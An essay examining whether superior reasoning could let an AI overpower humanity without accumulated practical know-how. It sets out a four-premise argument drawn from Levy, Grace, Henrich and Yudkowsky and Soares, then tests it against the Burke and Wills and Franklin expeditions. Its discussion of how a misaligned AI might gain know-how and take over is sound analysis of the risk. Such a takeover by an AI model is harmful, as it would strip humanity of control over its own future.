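# Can reasoning ability replace accumulated practical knowledge in an AI takeover?

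## The question and the argument behind it

In an AI takeover, one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will. People fear this because an advanced AI might have aims that conflict with human ones and might be strong enough to achieve them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes such an AI as "misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". The debate over practical knowledge concerns only whether an AI could overpower humanity, not what it would want. One side holds that an AI that reasoned well enough could do so whatever it lacked at the start. The other side holds that people owe their power to practical knowledge built up over many generations, and that a newcomer that reasoned better but had none of this knowledge would achieve little.

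### Reasoning, know-how and culture

Both sides often mean different things by "intelligence", so narrower terms are useful. *Reasoning ability* is the capacity to draw correct conclusions and make good plans from the information available. A visitor uses it to work out the quickest route across an unfamiliar city from a map and a timetable. *Know-how* is practical knowledge of how to do something, such as bake a loaf or back a trailer into a garage, whether or not its holder can explain it. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that its holders have not put into words, or cannot. A baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough but cannot tell an apprentice exactly what to feel for. *Local knowledge* consists of know-how and facts that hold for one place, group or organisation. The visitor cannot learn from the map, however long they study it, that the station lift is out of order or which clerk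 at the town hall answers letters.

*Cumulative culture* is the stock of know-how, tools and institutions that people have improved over generations beyond what one person could invent. An Arizona State University (ASU) page for the public gives building a house and cooking a meal as examples, and contrasts them with flying, which a bird may need a few tries to master but doesn't need to be taught. Each person acquires part of this stock by *social learning*, which means watching, copying or taking lessons from others. People can learn a technique without knowing why it works, which researchers call *causal opacity*. For example, many good cooks rest a roast before carving it but could not say what the resting does. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the term *collective brain* for a population whose members innovate by sharing and recombining what they know.

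### From human dominance to machine dominance

The usual argument for worry starts with other animals. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet people decide whether gorillas survive, and the common explanation is that people are smarter. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which lays out this standard view to challenge it, describes general intelligence as "what explains our dominance". The argument then applies the same pattern to a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. If one appeared, humans would stand to it roughly as gorillas stand to humans. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the field, draws this conclusion when it says that such systems might decide to end human existence and that "given their superior intelligence, they will have the power to do so".

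Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares, defend the inference in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's thesis is that anyone who builds superhuman AI should expect humanity to lose control of it, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that over thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees none. They write that humans have abilities that "put the fate of the planet into our hands", and that the source of those abilities "has to do with our brains". *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also in the supplement, adds an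 argument from chess. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, can start a game without one of his rooks and probably still beat an ordinary player. The wider the gap in skill, the more pieces the stronger player can do without. By analogy, a superintelligence could start with far fewer resources than humanity and still prevail.

The answer depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to think of "artificial book smarts". They use the word for whatever does the work of prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (choosing actions that bring about a given outcome), which is much broader than reasoning ability. One of their examples of a superhuman predictor is the stock market, which is accurate because it pools the knowledge of many traders, so it is closer to a collective brain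 than to a lone genius. MIRI's *The Problem* uses an even broader definition, in which superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans "in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". An AI that meets this definition can certainly win a war against people, because the definition requires superior military capacity. A sceptic about takeover can accept this and still doubt that an AI that was better only at reasoning would become better at the rest.

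The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran into the same difficulty in conversation. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence* (May 2026), he recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had in effect defined power. He now thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together, and only weakly from the talent that makes a good physicist.

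### The argument in four premises

The case against takeover by a mere reasoner is easiest to examine as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human power comes mainly from cumulative culture, and much less from the reasoning of individuals.
2. What explains human power is also what an AI would need in order to overpower humans.
3. An AI that merely reasoned better than people would lack the know-how that a takeover requires.
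4. It could not get that know-how in time, whether by inference, by reading, by experiment or with help from people.

If all four premises hold, better reasoning would not by itself let an AI take over. The philosopher Neil Levy makes the argument most fully in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). He defends the first premise at length and the second with some hesitation, and he gives up much of the fourth.

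### What made humans powerful

Levy takes human intelligence to mean the problem-solving powers that people have "in virtue of our clever brains", which is close to reasoning ability. He claims that people are not very far ahead of gorillas or baboons in this respect. He calls the contrary belief the "Martian model", after the novel and film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives by applying science to one problem after another. According to this model, a clever individual can reason through any hardship. Levy finds a scholarly version in the work of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that humans spread across the planet because they alone have a general intelligence that can cope with new problems.

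Levy's main counterexample is life in the Arctic. Inuit clothing makers stretch, scrape, moisten and again stretch caribou skins, then sew them into parkas that hold heat and let moisture out. Inuit footwear combines three layers of differently designed stockings with two kinds of boots. The snow houses of the central Inuit stay above 10°C inside when it is below −25°C outside, while the walls stay near freezing so that they do not melt. Levy argues that no one could think of all this alone, and that European explorers stranded in the Arctic and in central Australia died because they lacked such knowledge.

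Levy adds evidence that people are innately inclined to copy others' solutions. In a 1993 experiment by Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello, as Levy describes it, the experimenters showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake held tines down, a poor method because the sweets slip through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, but the children copied what they had seen. If people imitate even when a moment's thought would give them a better method, our species has presumably gained more from imitation than from thought. Levy also notes that human mastery of the world has grown enormously over the last 50,000 years, although brains have probably changed little in that time.

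Henrich, on whose research Levy draws, says much the same in an interview with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation: humans owe their adaptability to "our unique ability to learn from others, not to our raw brainpower". In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he maintains that natural selection favoured the human capacity for culture in its own right, and he rejects the objection that culture is merely a product of intelligence. A comparison of toddlers with two other species of ape fits his view. According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex about Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, Tomasello and colleagues found that the three species performed about equally in memory, logic and spatial reasoning, but the children were far better at learning from another individual. Toddlers' minds are still developing, though, so the result is better evidence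 of which human advantage appears first than of how large each becomes in adults.

Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, reaches the first premise by a different argument. Grace (2022), *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists weak points in the argument that AI threatens human existence. One section, "Human success isn't from individual intelligence", compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture and electronics. Grace attributes most of Bob's advantages to the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between her time and his. She also credits better coordination, since Bob has banks and instant messaging, while Alice had only occasional meetings of tribes.

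This evidence supports the premise well as a claim about people, but all of it concerns minds within the human range. The deaths of stranded explorers show that ordinary intelligent adults could not rebuild a culture's know-how in the months or years they had. Levy is extrapolating from human cases when he says that nobody ever could, and superintelligence is by definition outside the human range.

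### Would an AI need what humans needed?

Levy sees that the second premise does not follow from the first. Outside sport, where rules fix how people compete, "success in competition does not depend on any one set of capacities". Humans may outcompete birds without learning to fly, and machines might beat humans by sheer reasoning even though humans did not become dominant that way. Levy answers that people assume a smarter machine would be more powerful because they find the Martian model natural, and that model is false. This removes one reason for fear but gives no reason to think that a much better reasoner would fail. Levy closes the paper by denying that he has a decisive argument.

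He even offers two reasons why an AI might manage without culture. In humans, culture corrects faults of the individual mind, such as the habit of looking for evidence in favour of one's own theory, and designers could leave those faults out of a machine. Culture is also most useful when the environment changes at a moderate pace, because genes can encode solutions to a stable environment and invention works better than imitation when the environment changes quickly.

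Levy has replies to both. Some mental shortcuts are unavoidable, because even choosing a restaurant involves endless factors that might matter, and no processor can check them all. Partisanship can also be useful, because rivals test each other's theories harder than their own. Mass media and the internet help imitation keep up with the pace of change. These replies make it plausible that a machine would need shortcuts and critics, but they do not show that it would need human culture in particular.

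Grace supports the second premise with the example of the Manhattan Project. Building the first atomic bombs took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She thinks people confuse the output of a person with the output of a society when they imagine an AI somewhat smarter than a human quickly producing better weapons than human societies can. The example is a reason to doubt that one or a few AI systems moderately above human level could do this. Grace explicitly leaves open what a large number of AI systems could do together.

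Soares answered Grace's list on Twitter with a line or less for each part. His only reply to the part containing the section on human success was that ribosomes show that "cognition-bound superpowers" exist. Ribosomes are the molecular machines that assemble proteins in every living cell. Presumably he meant that nature already contains manufacturing technology far beyond human industry, and that people could build their own under the laws of physics but haven't worked out the design. On this view, an entity that could work it out would not need a hundred thousand colleagues. The example shows that such machinery is possible. It is weaker support for the claim that thought alone could produce it, since ribosomes came from a very long process of trial and error without any reasoning.

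### Is the know-how missing, and would it stay missing?

Levy wrote in 2016, when, as he noted, no machine had anything like general intelligence. He discussed, as a remote possibility, an AI that learns the techniques of human culture from digitised books, journals, newspapers and novels. He conceded that such an AI, with the same culture as humans and more intelligence, would surpass them as long as the world stood still. He thought that very unlikely, because a snapshot of culture soon goes out of date. Developers now train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on a *text corpus*, a very large body of written material. Levy's special case has become the ordinary way to make an AI, so the third premise can no longer rest on the assumption that a highly intelligent machine would know nothing of human practice.

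One reason to doubt that reasoning can replace practical knowledge is that the text an AI learns from may leave some of that knowledge out. Levy says in a note that reading would be enough only if know-how could be restated as facts without significant loss. If some know-how resides in trained bodies, an AI would need a suitable body to acquire it. Grace points out that people also copy habits, learn directly from one another, and use objects that embody the work of others. A factory owner, for example, benefits from everything the factory's builders knew without having to know it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the related point that a system outside human institutions works in "a different knowledge environment" from the one that shaped human intelligence. Grace's best guess is still that AI systems would extract more from humanity's stock of information than humans do,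 and coordinate better. In that case, the mistake about the source of human power may make little difference to the outcome.

Whether reasoning can replace experiment depends on *feedback*, meaning information from the world about whether an action worked, and on how soon it comes. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human in three days, without using the games and strategy people had accumulated over centuries. But a game of Go ends with a definite result, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Someone who tries to win over a general or start up a chip factory may wait months to learn whether it worked, and may not get a second attempt.

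In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that "the ability to think trades off against the need for experimental results". A better mind gets more out of old data, finds quicker tests and runs many at once, so they expect the delay to be much smaller than it looks. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* proposes a different shortcut. AI systems would first improve AI research inside a data centre until they had a learning method that needed no more examples than a human does. They could then gather the data for the world's jobs in a few months. This assumes a great deal of progress in AI research before the systems start learning practical work. It also concerns jobs, in which workers already produce examples every day, whereas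 there are no past AI takeovers to learn from.

Sceptics have the most to say about the route in which an AI gets help from people. Grace observes that a person's power varies enormously depending on whether others employ, pay and listen to them, and humans may choose not to give AI systems the same opportunities. If AI systems have no wages or rights, the proceeds of their work go to their owners. An AI could face this obstacle even if it knew everything. But an AI that had these opportunities could use other people's know-how, much as the factory owner does.

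Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AIs developing a cumulative culture of their own, possibly a better one than humans have. So he can no longer rely on their lack of know-how for reassurance, and argues instead that AIs would have reason to keep humans flourishing. His paper therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, namely that intelligence without culture is less dangerous than people think.

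### Three questions that run together

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether reasoning explains human success, which is a question about the past that evidence like Henrich's can settle. The second is whether an AI would lack know-how. That depends on how its developers build and train it, and the answer is different for a language model than for the isolated thinker in Levy's argument. The third is whether an AI could acquire the know-how it lacked, which depends on time, feedback and who is willing to help. Answering the first question doesn't settle the other two. Someone who accepts everything Henrich says about the Inuit can still fear a machine that has read ethnographies of them, and even if reasoning was the key to human history, a machine might not be able to learn to run a war from books.

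Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, counts "Would misaligned AI actually succeed in overthrowing humanity?" among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not conclusively settled. The cases that bear on it relate to different premises of the argument. The expeditions to Cooper Creek and King William Island, and the inherited techniques for preparing cassava and making bows, test whether human power comes from culture (premise 1). The Spanish and Portuguese conquests test whether overpowering people takes the knowledge that made them strong (premise 2). Tests of language models' practical knowledge and the published takeover scenarios bear on what an AI would lack (premise 3). A thought experiment about a falling apple, the trials of AI agents in a shop and in unfamiliar games, and the prospect of many AI copies sharing what they learn bear on whether an AI could make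 up the deficit in time (premise 4).

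## Burke, Wills and King at Cooper Creek

Levy cites the deaths of explorers in central Australia who belonged to the Victorian Exploring Expedition, which left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross the continent from south to north. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, was a police superintendent who had never explored before. William John Wills, the surveyor, became his deputy. In December, Burke and Wills left four men at a depot on Cooper Creek, a string of waterholes in the desert, and set off for the north coast with John King and Charles Gray. They reached tidal water in February 1861 and turned back short of food, and Gray died on the return journey.

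### April to September 1861

The three survivors rode up to the depot at about 7:30 p.m. on 21 April. King told his rescuers that the depot party had left that same day (*Narrative of John King*). He later testified to an official inquiry that they would have arrived in time if they had not stopped for a day to bury Gray (*Minutes of Evidence*, Burke & Wills Web).

Burke, Wills and King dug up the food that the depot party had buried for them, about fifty pounds each of flour, oatmeal and sugar, with some rice and dried meat. Burke hoped to make it last forty days. He decided to head for a cattle station near Mount Hopeless, which he believed was within 150 miles. The men had lost both camels by about 10 May, and lack of water twice forced them back to the creek.

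The Yandruwandha, whose country lies along the creek, fed them. In *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide*, Wills recorded that they gave fish and cake on 2 May, and that on 7 May they served fish and nardoo bread until he and Burke could eat no more. Nardoo is a small fern with clover-like leaves that springs up on mudflats after rain. When it dies, it leaves hard spore cases up to five millimetres across, which people grind into flour.

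Wills knew nardoo bread but could not recognise the plant it came from. On 10 May he went out to gather nardoo and could not find "a single tree of it". The next day Burke and King went to the Yandruwandha camp "determined to ascertain all particulars about the nardoo", but its people had moved. A longer search on 14 May also found nobody. On 17 May King noticed what he took for clover, looked closer and saw the nardoo seeds.

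At the end of the month Wills walked back to the depot to leave a note. About twenty Yandruwandha met him on the way, carried his pack to their camp and fed him. Others brought fish to Burke and King. According to King, one of these visitors ran off with an oilcloth, and Burke fired a revolver over his head. Another laid a boomerang on King's shoulder and warned him by signs not to call out, and King fired over the heads of the group. That night a large party came back with cooked fish. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and shouted to King to fire again, and the visitors fled.

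Wills, meanwhile, had been staying with a nearby group, and he persuaded Burke and King to move next to its camp. When the three men arrived on 7 June, the camp was empty. They spent the rest of the month gathering and pounding nardoo, which they ate with an occasional crow and the last of the camel meat. By 20 June they had only nardoo, and all three were getting weaker. At the end of the month Burke and King left Wills with food, water and firewood, as he had urged, and went to look for the Yandruwandha. Burke died two days later. King went back and found Wills dead.

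King then followed footprints to a Yandruwandha camp. After four days his hosts signalled that he should leave, but he pretended not to understand and followed them. He shot birds for them and treated a woman's sore arm. They gave him fish and nardoo and helped him build shelters. A relief party led by Alfred Howitt found him on 15 September. *A W Howitt's diary* describes King as "wasted to a shadow".

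### Nardoo and the diagnosis of beriberi

In 1994 Earl and McCleary argued in *Nature* that the men had suffered from beriberi, the disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1 (thiamine). For many years people had assumed instead that nardoo simply had little food value. The anthropologist Philip Clarke follows Earl and McCleary's explanation in a chapter of CSIRO Publishing's *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills*, which also appears in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023).

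Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys thiamine by splitting the molecule in two. The body needs thiamine to get energy from food. According to *Naturally Occurring Food Toxins*, a shortage leads to weakness and weight loss, and a severe shortage weakens the muscles so much that the patient walks unsteadily. Cooking destroys most thiaminases, but the medical review *Wernicke's encephalopathy* notes that the one in nardoo can withstand high temperatures. Boiling and baking, probably the first precautions a stranger would think of, would therefore not have made nardoo safe to eat.

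Several pieces of evidence support the diagnosis of thiamine deficiency. On 14 June Wills wrote that Burke and King were "beginning to feel very unsteady in the legs". King had nerve damage for the rest of his life. *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006), a blog about ferns, reports that the researchers found the classic progression of thiamine deficiency in the explorers' journals. Thiaminase in food can make people ill. *Thiamine Deficiency in Tropical Pediatrics* describes outbreaks in western Nigeria among people who had eaten a larva containing it. They developed tremor, unsteadiness and confusion, and prompt treatment with thiamine reversed even coma within 72 hours.

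Other evidence fits this explanation less well. King told the inquiry that he and Gray had pains in the legs and back on the march from the coast, before they had eaten any nardoo. For a month each man had lived on four ounces of flour and ten strips of dried meat a day, plus whatever portulaca, a wild leafy plant, he could pick. On 26 April, according to the journals his father edited in *Through the Interior of Australia from Melbourne to the Gulf of Carpentaria*, Wills wrote that the "leg-tied feeling" had gone after a few days of depot food. The men may already have been short of thiamine, or simply starved and exhausted. Severe beriberi usually takes away the appetite, but Wills had a good one to the end. In his last entry he gave his pulse as 48, and a slow pulse is common in ordinary starvation. The men had also lost most of their clothes and bedding in a fire, and the June nights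 were very cold.

Nardoo contains an enzyme that breaks down thiamine, and a lack of thiamine probably contributed to the deaths of both Burke and Wills. It is less certain that this was the main cause, because no physician examined either man and nobody could have measured thiamine in 1861. *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, from the Friends of the ANBG, a botanic gardens support group, says the two "probably died of beri-beri", which is about right.

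### Which step did they miss?

The usual story is that the Yandruwandha had a way of making nardoo safe and the explorers left out part of it, but accounts differ on which part. State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides* says it was soaking the seed in water. According to ANPSA, the Australian native plants society, people mixed the flour with a great deal of water, which washed the enzyme away or diluted it. ANBG's *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia*, from the national botanic gardens, describes a different method, used in north-west Victoria, where people roasted the spore cases, threw the cases away and ground only the spores. The Dig Tree's *bush tucker* says instead that nardoo "had to be eaten with protein". Friends of the ANBG say that processing neutralised only part of the enzyme and that a varied diet supplied the vitamins.

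Nineteenth-century observers of nardoo preparation described no step that would obviously remove a poison. Howitt wrote in September 1861 that the women cleaned sand from the seeds, pounded them between two stones and baked the flour as cakes. Bancroft, whose 1894 description Clarke quotes, saw people in south-west Queensland pound the cases, knead the flour with water and bake the dough in ashes. Welch, in *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek*, recalled that women sprinkled water on the flour as they ground it, so that a raw paste ran down a groove into a wooden bowl. Wills had eaten this paste on 3 June and liked it. Water that is eaten with the paste dilutes the enzyme but does not wash it out.

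So the explorers may have missed a soaking step that these observers also overlooked, or the important difference may have been the fish. *Wernicke's encephalopathy* calls it speculation that the men soaked the fern too briefly. Europeans could live on nardoo for a time, as two other members of the expedition did. In late 1860 Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson got lost while carrying messages to Burke. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them with local people at Torowoto and went for help. The two men survived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day and were baking their own cakes when rescuers arrived. But they ate less of it than Burke's party, for a shorter time, and had not just walked back from the Gulf.

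### Three different failures

The most obvious failure was that the men did not know how to use nardoo. At first they realized this, so between 10 and 14 May they searched for the plant and made two trips to find people who could show it to them.

They also didn't realize that they might be missing something about how to prepare nardoo. When King found the seeds, Wills wrote that "with the knowledge of this plant" they could support themselves on the creek. After that the journal mentions no further attempt to find out how to prepare it, although on 4 June Wills did go to learn about his hosts' "ways and manners". People who don't know that they lack a piece of knowledge have no reason to ask for it or to be careful. The gap was hard to notice because nardoo tasted good and satisfied hunger while the damage built up over weeks. Cassava, a root crop, poses the same difficulty. Wills did become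 suspicious. On 15 June he decided to eat less nardoo, and on 20 June he wrote, "I cannot understand this nardoo at all", but by then he was too weak to gather food.

The remaining failure was that the men lost contact with the Yandruwandha, who had the knowledge they needed. The records from 1861 show that the men both accepted and refused help. They accepted food at least half a dozen times between 24 April and early June, and they repeatedly went looking for their hosts. King describes a refusal on only one night, when Burke turned down fish that he and King later ate. According to King, Burke thought that if he became too friendly, the Yandruwandha would always be at the camp. Retellings often explain the loss of contact by saying that the men refused help. State Library Victoria says that Burke disliked depending on "inferiors" and rudely refused gifts of food, and Clarke writes that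 he was reluctant to accept help for a long while.

The State Library of South Australia's *Taking it to the edge* instead blames the men for not watching closely enough when the Aboriginal people showed them how to use nardoo. King recalled that on one visit Burke and Wills ate as much nardoo cake as they wanted, but the language barrier kept them from explaining that they wished to learn how to find the seed.

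It is also uncertain whether the shots drove the Yandruwandha away. The camp was empty within days, which suggests they did. But the Yandruwandha had also moved on in May, when nobody had fired at them, and by King's account they hosted Wills for two days after the shooting before making signs for him to leave. Guests were a burden in any case, because grinding nardoo took so much work that the neighbouring Diyari had a word, meaning "always pounding", for the lament of women during droughts. King admitted to the inquiry that he had been weak in mind and body when he gave his narrative and had got some of the numbers of days wrong, so the exact order of these events is uncertain. Still, firing at the only people who could feed them was a terrible risk, and Burke may have taken it partly because he thought he could now make his own bread.

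### What a better reasoner could have worked out

A far better reasoner in Wills's position would have had very little equipment. On 27 April Wills listed his remaining instruments as a watch, two compasses and a thermometer. None of these could detect an enzyme, and the science of 1861 had no concept of a vitamin. *A fresh look at thiamine deficiency* describes how naval surgeons in the Dutch East Indies later connected beriberi with diet, after observing that 60% of Javanese sailors had the disease, compared with 1% of Europeans who served on the same ships but ate different food. The underlying cause still remained obscure for years, and chemists did not isolate thiamine until 1926. Such a reasoner might have suspected a poison that survived cooking, but could not have confirmed it.

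Wills could have made a comparison like the surgeons', though, because it needed no laboratory. The Yandruwandha ate nardoo and stayed strong, while he grew weaker on it. The difference had to come from the preparation, the other food or the condition of the men when they started. In his last entry Wills guessed that the local food lacked fat and sugar, which was probably wrong, but he had correctly concluded that he could not live on nardoo alone. A better reasoner could have reached that conclusion several weeks earlier.

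The men could have reasoned that something was wrong well before they could have worked out how to fix it, because finding a remedy by experiment would have been much harder. They could have washed the flour, or had one man eat none of it, and waited to see who improved. But with only three people, all already half-starved and cold, the result would have meant little, and each trial would have used up days of food and strength.

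But Burke, Wills and King could have lived on fish without solving the problem of nardoo. They had fish-hooks, and on 2 May they traded some to the Yandruwandha for a meal. At the end of September, two of Howitt's men caught 72 pounds of fish at Cooper Creek between three o'clock and sundown. Fish may bite less in the cold of June, but the Yandruwandha were catching plenty in nets then.

The men had missed a simpler chance of rescue earlier. When they left the depot in April, they put everything back as they had found it and cut no new mark on the tree that showed where to dig. William Brahe, who had been in charge of the depot, returned on 8 May with another member of the expedition, saw no sign of Burke and left. The three men were then about 35 miles away. King told the inquiry that they had not expected anyone to come back. They could have foreseen that someone might without any knowledge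 of the desert, and a new mark on the tree could have saved them.

The case therefore supports the importance of know-how less clearly than its usual retelling suggests. Three intelligent adults could not work out how to use one local food safely, and a much better mind might also have failed with the time and equipment they had. But that mind would have had a good chance of getting them home by other means. King survived without reporting that he had learned the technique. His hosts did the pounding and fishing, and he gave them birds and medical help in return.

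### What a reader would know today

Someone stranded at Cooper Creek after reading today's books and websites would be much better off. They could recognise the fern from photographs. They would know that nardoo contains an enzyme that cooking may not destroy, and that they should eat other foods with it and avoid relying on their own bread. They would be less sure how to prepare it, since the sources disagree about soaking, roasting and protein. Some published information was also wrong. Welch complained that a well-known Queensland botanist had identified the "true nardoo" of Cooper Creek as the seed of a different plant. Today's reader would mainly gain a warning that something is missing, which Wills did not have on 17 May.

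The expedition already had part of this knowledge. Hermann Beckler, its doctor, went with Dick to rescue Lyons and McPherson and wrote in his journal on 27 December 1860 that their flour came from the spore cases of a small plant with leaves like clover. Burke's party had left for the Gulf eleven days earlier and never learned this. Had they known, they would not have spent a week in May looking for a tree, but they still would not have known about the danger of the enzyme, which nobody had yet written down. That warning exists because observers such as Howitt and Bancroft later recorded how Aboriginal people prepared nardoo, and chemists in the following century examined the fern and read the dead men's journals.

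## Expeditions on King William Island: Franklin and Amundsen

Writers who stress know-how over intelligence often pair Cooper Creek with a disaster in the Canadian Arctic. Unlike Cooper Creek, the Arctic case allows a comparison, because a second expedition later wintered on the same island and did well. In May 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic officer, left England with two Royal Navy ships, *Erebus* and *Terror*, to find the Northwest Passage from the Atlantic to the Pacific. Five men went home from Greenland, leaving 129. They spent the first winter in harbour at Beechey Island, where three died.

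Ice trapped the ships off the north-west coast of King William Island on 12 September 1846, according to the chronology in *Franklin expedition lead exposure* (Swanston, Varney and colleagues, 2018). The ice did not break up the next summer, and Franklin died in 1847. On 22 April 1848 the 105 men still alive abandoned the ships under Captain Francis Crozier. They headed south along the coast, dragging boats on sledges and hoping to reach a fur-trading post on the mainland, but all of them died.

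The Norwegian Roald Amundsen reached the island in 1903 with six men in a converted herring boat, the *Gjøa*, and spent two winters in a small harbour on its south-east coast. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how he sought out the Netsilik, the Inuit of the area, and learned from them to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. An older man named Teraiu taught him to build snow houses. In 1906 the *Gjøa* became the first ship to complete the Northwest Passage. One of the crew had died of illness that spring, long after they left the island.

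### What a snow house depends on

The Netsilik and their neighbours wintered on the sea ice in the snow houses that Levy cites. These could be 10°C to 20°C inside when the monthly average outside was −25°C to −35°C. The builder cut blocks of snow with a serrated bone knife and stacked them into a dome about three metres high, over a pit with raised sleeping platforms. A long entrance tunnel with several low doors entered below the level of the room, so that warm air, which rises, did not escape through it. Skins hung inside the dome, held up by toggles on the outside, and kept the warm air off the snow.

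The heat came from a lamp, since there was no wood to burn. People carved the lamp from soapstone, gave it a long moss wick and filled it with rendered seal fat. They caught the seals at the breathing holes that the animals keep open in the ice. Hunters worked in teams to watch many holes, and chose places where snow muffled their footsteps. Each man opened a hole with the bone end of his harpoon and smelled it to check that a seal still used it. He felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler, packed snow over the hole until only a small gap remained, and fastened a tuft of down there. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

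Nobody could stand still for hours in that cold without very good clothes, so the seal hunt depended on an earlier caribou hunt. The best skins came from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. Women sewed them with sinew from around the animal's spine, which they cleaned, scraped, shredded and twisted into thread. Their needles made holes narrower than the thread, and a double stitch kept boots watertight. Caribou also supplied the antler for the harpoon's shaft and the sinew for its line.

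A stranger who worked out the shape of the snow house would therefore still have been cold without the lamp, the seal and the clothes. If he discovered in January that he needed skins taken in autumn, he would have had to wait most of a year. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich estimate in *The cultural evolution of technology* that an instruction manual for Inuit technology would run to hundreds of pages. A competent Inuk would also have needed volumes of similar length on natural history, social rules, language and beliefs.

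### The "lost European explorer experiment"

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich describe a pattern that they say has recurred for centuries. Explorers get stranded in a place where local people flourish, fail to learn how to live there despite having ample time, and suffer or die unless the local people help them. Their main example is Franklin, whose expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years. The Inuit lived well on King William Island, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Holmes (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, an article on Henrich's work, adds that Franklin's men were mostly young and healthy, with no children or old people to support. They were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to work out how to survive, but they starved, whereas Amundsen asked for instruction and lived.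 Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone does not explain how humans adapt to new environments.

Amundsen had other advantages, however. His party of seven had provisions for about five years and a ship in a sheltered harbour, so they could probably have survived both winters without learning anything from the Netsilik. Their teaching made him a far better traveller, and he later used it to beat Robert Falcon Scott to the South Pole. Amundsen also had a better map than Franklin, whose charts showed King William Island as part of the mainland. The only route therefore appeared to be along the western side, where heavy ice drifts down from the north. Amundsen went round the east side, through a strait that John Rae had found in 1854.

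Rae is a better example of know-how keeping people alive. He was a Scottish doctor with the Hudson's Bay Company, a fur-trading firm, and had learned from Cree and Inuit people how to hunt, travel on snowshoes and build snow houses. In the winter of 1846–47, while Franklin's ships lay in the ice, Rae and about a dozen men lived at Repulse Bay, several hundred kilometres to the south-east. They had brought food for only a few months and lived mainly on caribou and fish. He wintered there again in 1853–54 with a smaller party, and on that journey Inuit told him about white men who had starved to death. But a dozen men need far less game than 105, so even Rae's success does not show that the same skills would have saved Franklin's whole company.

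### What killed Franklin's men

If ignorance of Inuit methods was enough to kill a British crew, other British crews should have died too. *Too far from shore*, by the archaeologists Park and Stenton, examines six Navy expeditions to the Arctic between 1819 and 1855 that used the same basic technology and strategy as Franklin. On average they lost 1.67% of their men a year, little more than the 1.38% in the Navy as a whole in the 1830s. The worst of the six lost 2.97% a year. At ordinary rates, Franklin would have lost five to seven men in three years.

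Park and Stenton think the decisive difference was where the ships spent the winter. Other expeditions wintered in harbour and sent out hunting parties, some of which brought back thousands of pounds of meat and fish. Franklin had orders to find a safe harbour, but in 1846 ice trapped his ships at least 20 kilometres from land. Perhaps he had gambled on crossing the strait before the autumn freeze. Archaeologists have found only one camp from the expedition on the nearest coast, where regular hunting would have left many. By the time the men abandoned the ships, they had gone about 21 months with very little fresh food.

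The archaeologists Park and Stenton suspect beriberi, the same thiamine deficiency that probably weakened Burke and Wills. Thiamine breaks down in stored food, and the Navy carried lemon juice against scurvy but nothing against beriberi. The timing fits, since a party that went ashore in spring 1847 left a note reporting "All well", but 24 men were dead by the following April. Beriberi weakens the legs, a serious handicap for men hauling boats, and at least 25 of the 105 died within 100 kilometres of the ships. In the early twentieth century, people in poor Newfoundland fishing villages who lived all winter on white flour, salt meat and tea often developed beriberi by late spring, and most recovered once they had fresh food again. Park and Stenton infer the deficiency from the men's diet and the pattern of deaths, and they have no direct evidence from the bodies.

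Scurvy may also have played a part. The bones show no sign of it, but Swanston and colleagues explain that scurvy marks bone only when the patient starts to recover, and these men may never have started to. Crews who searched for Franklin did suffer from it.

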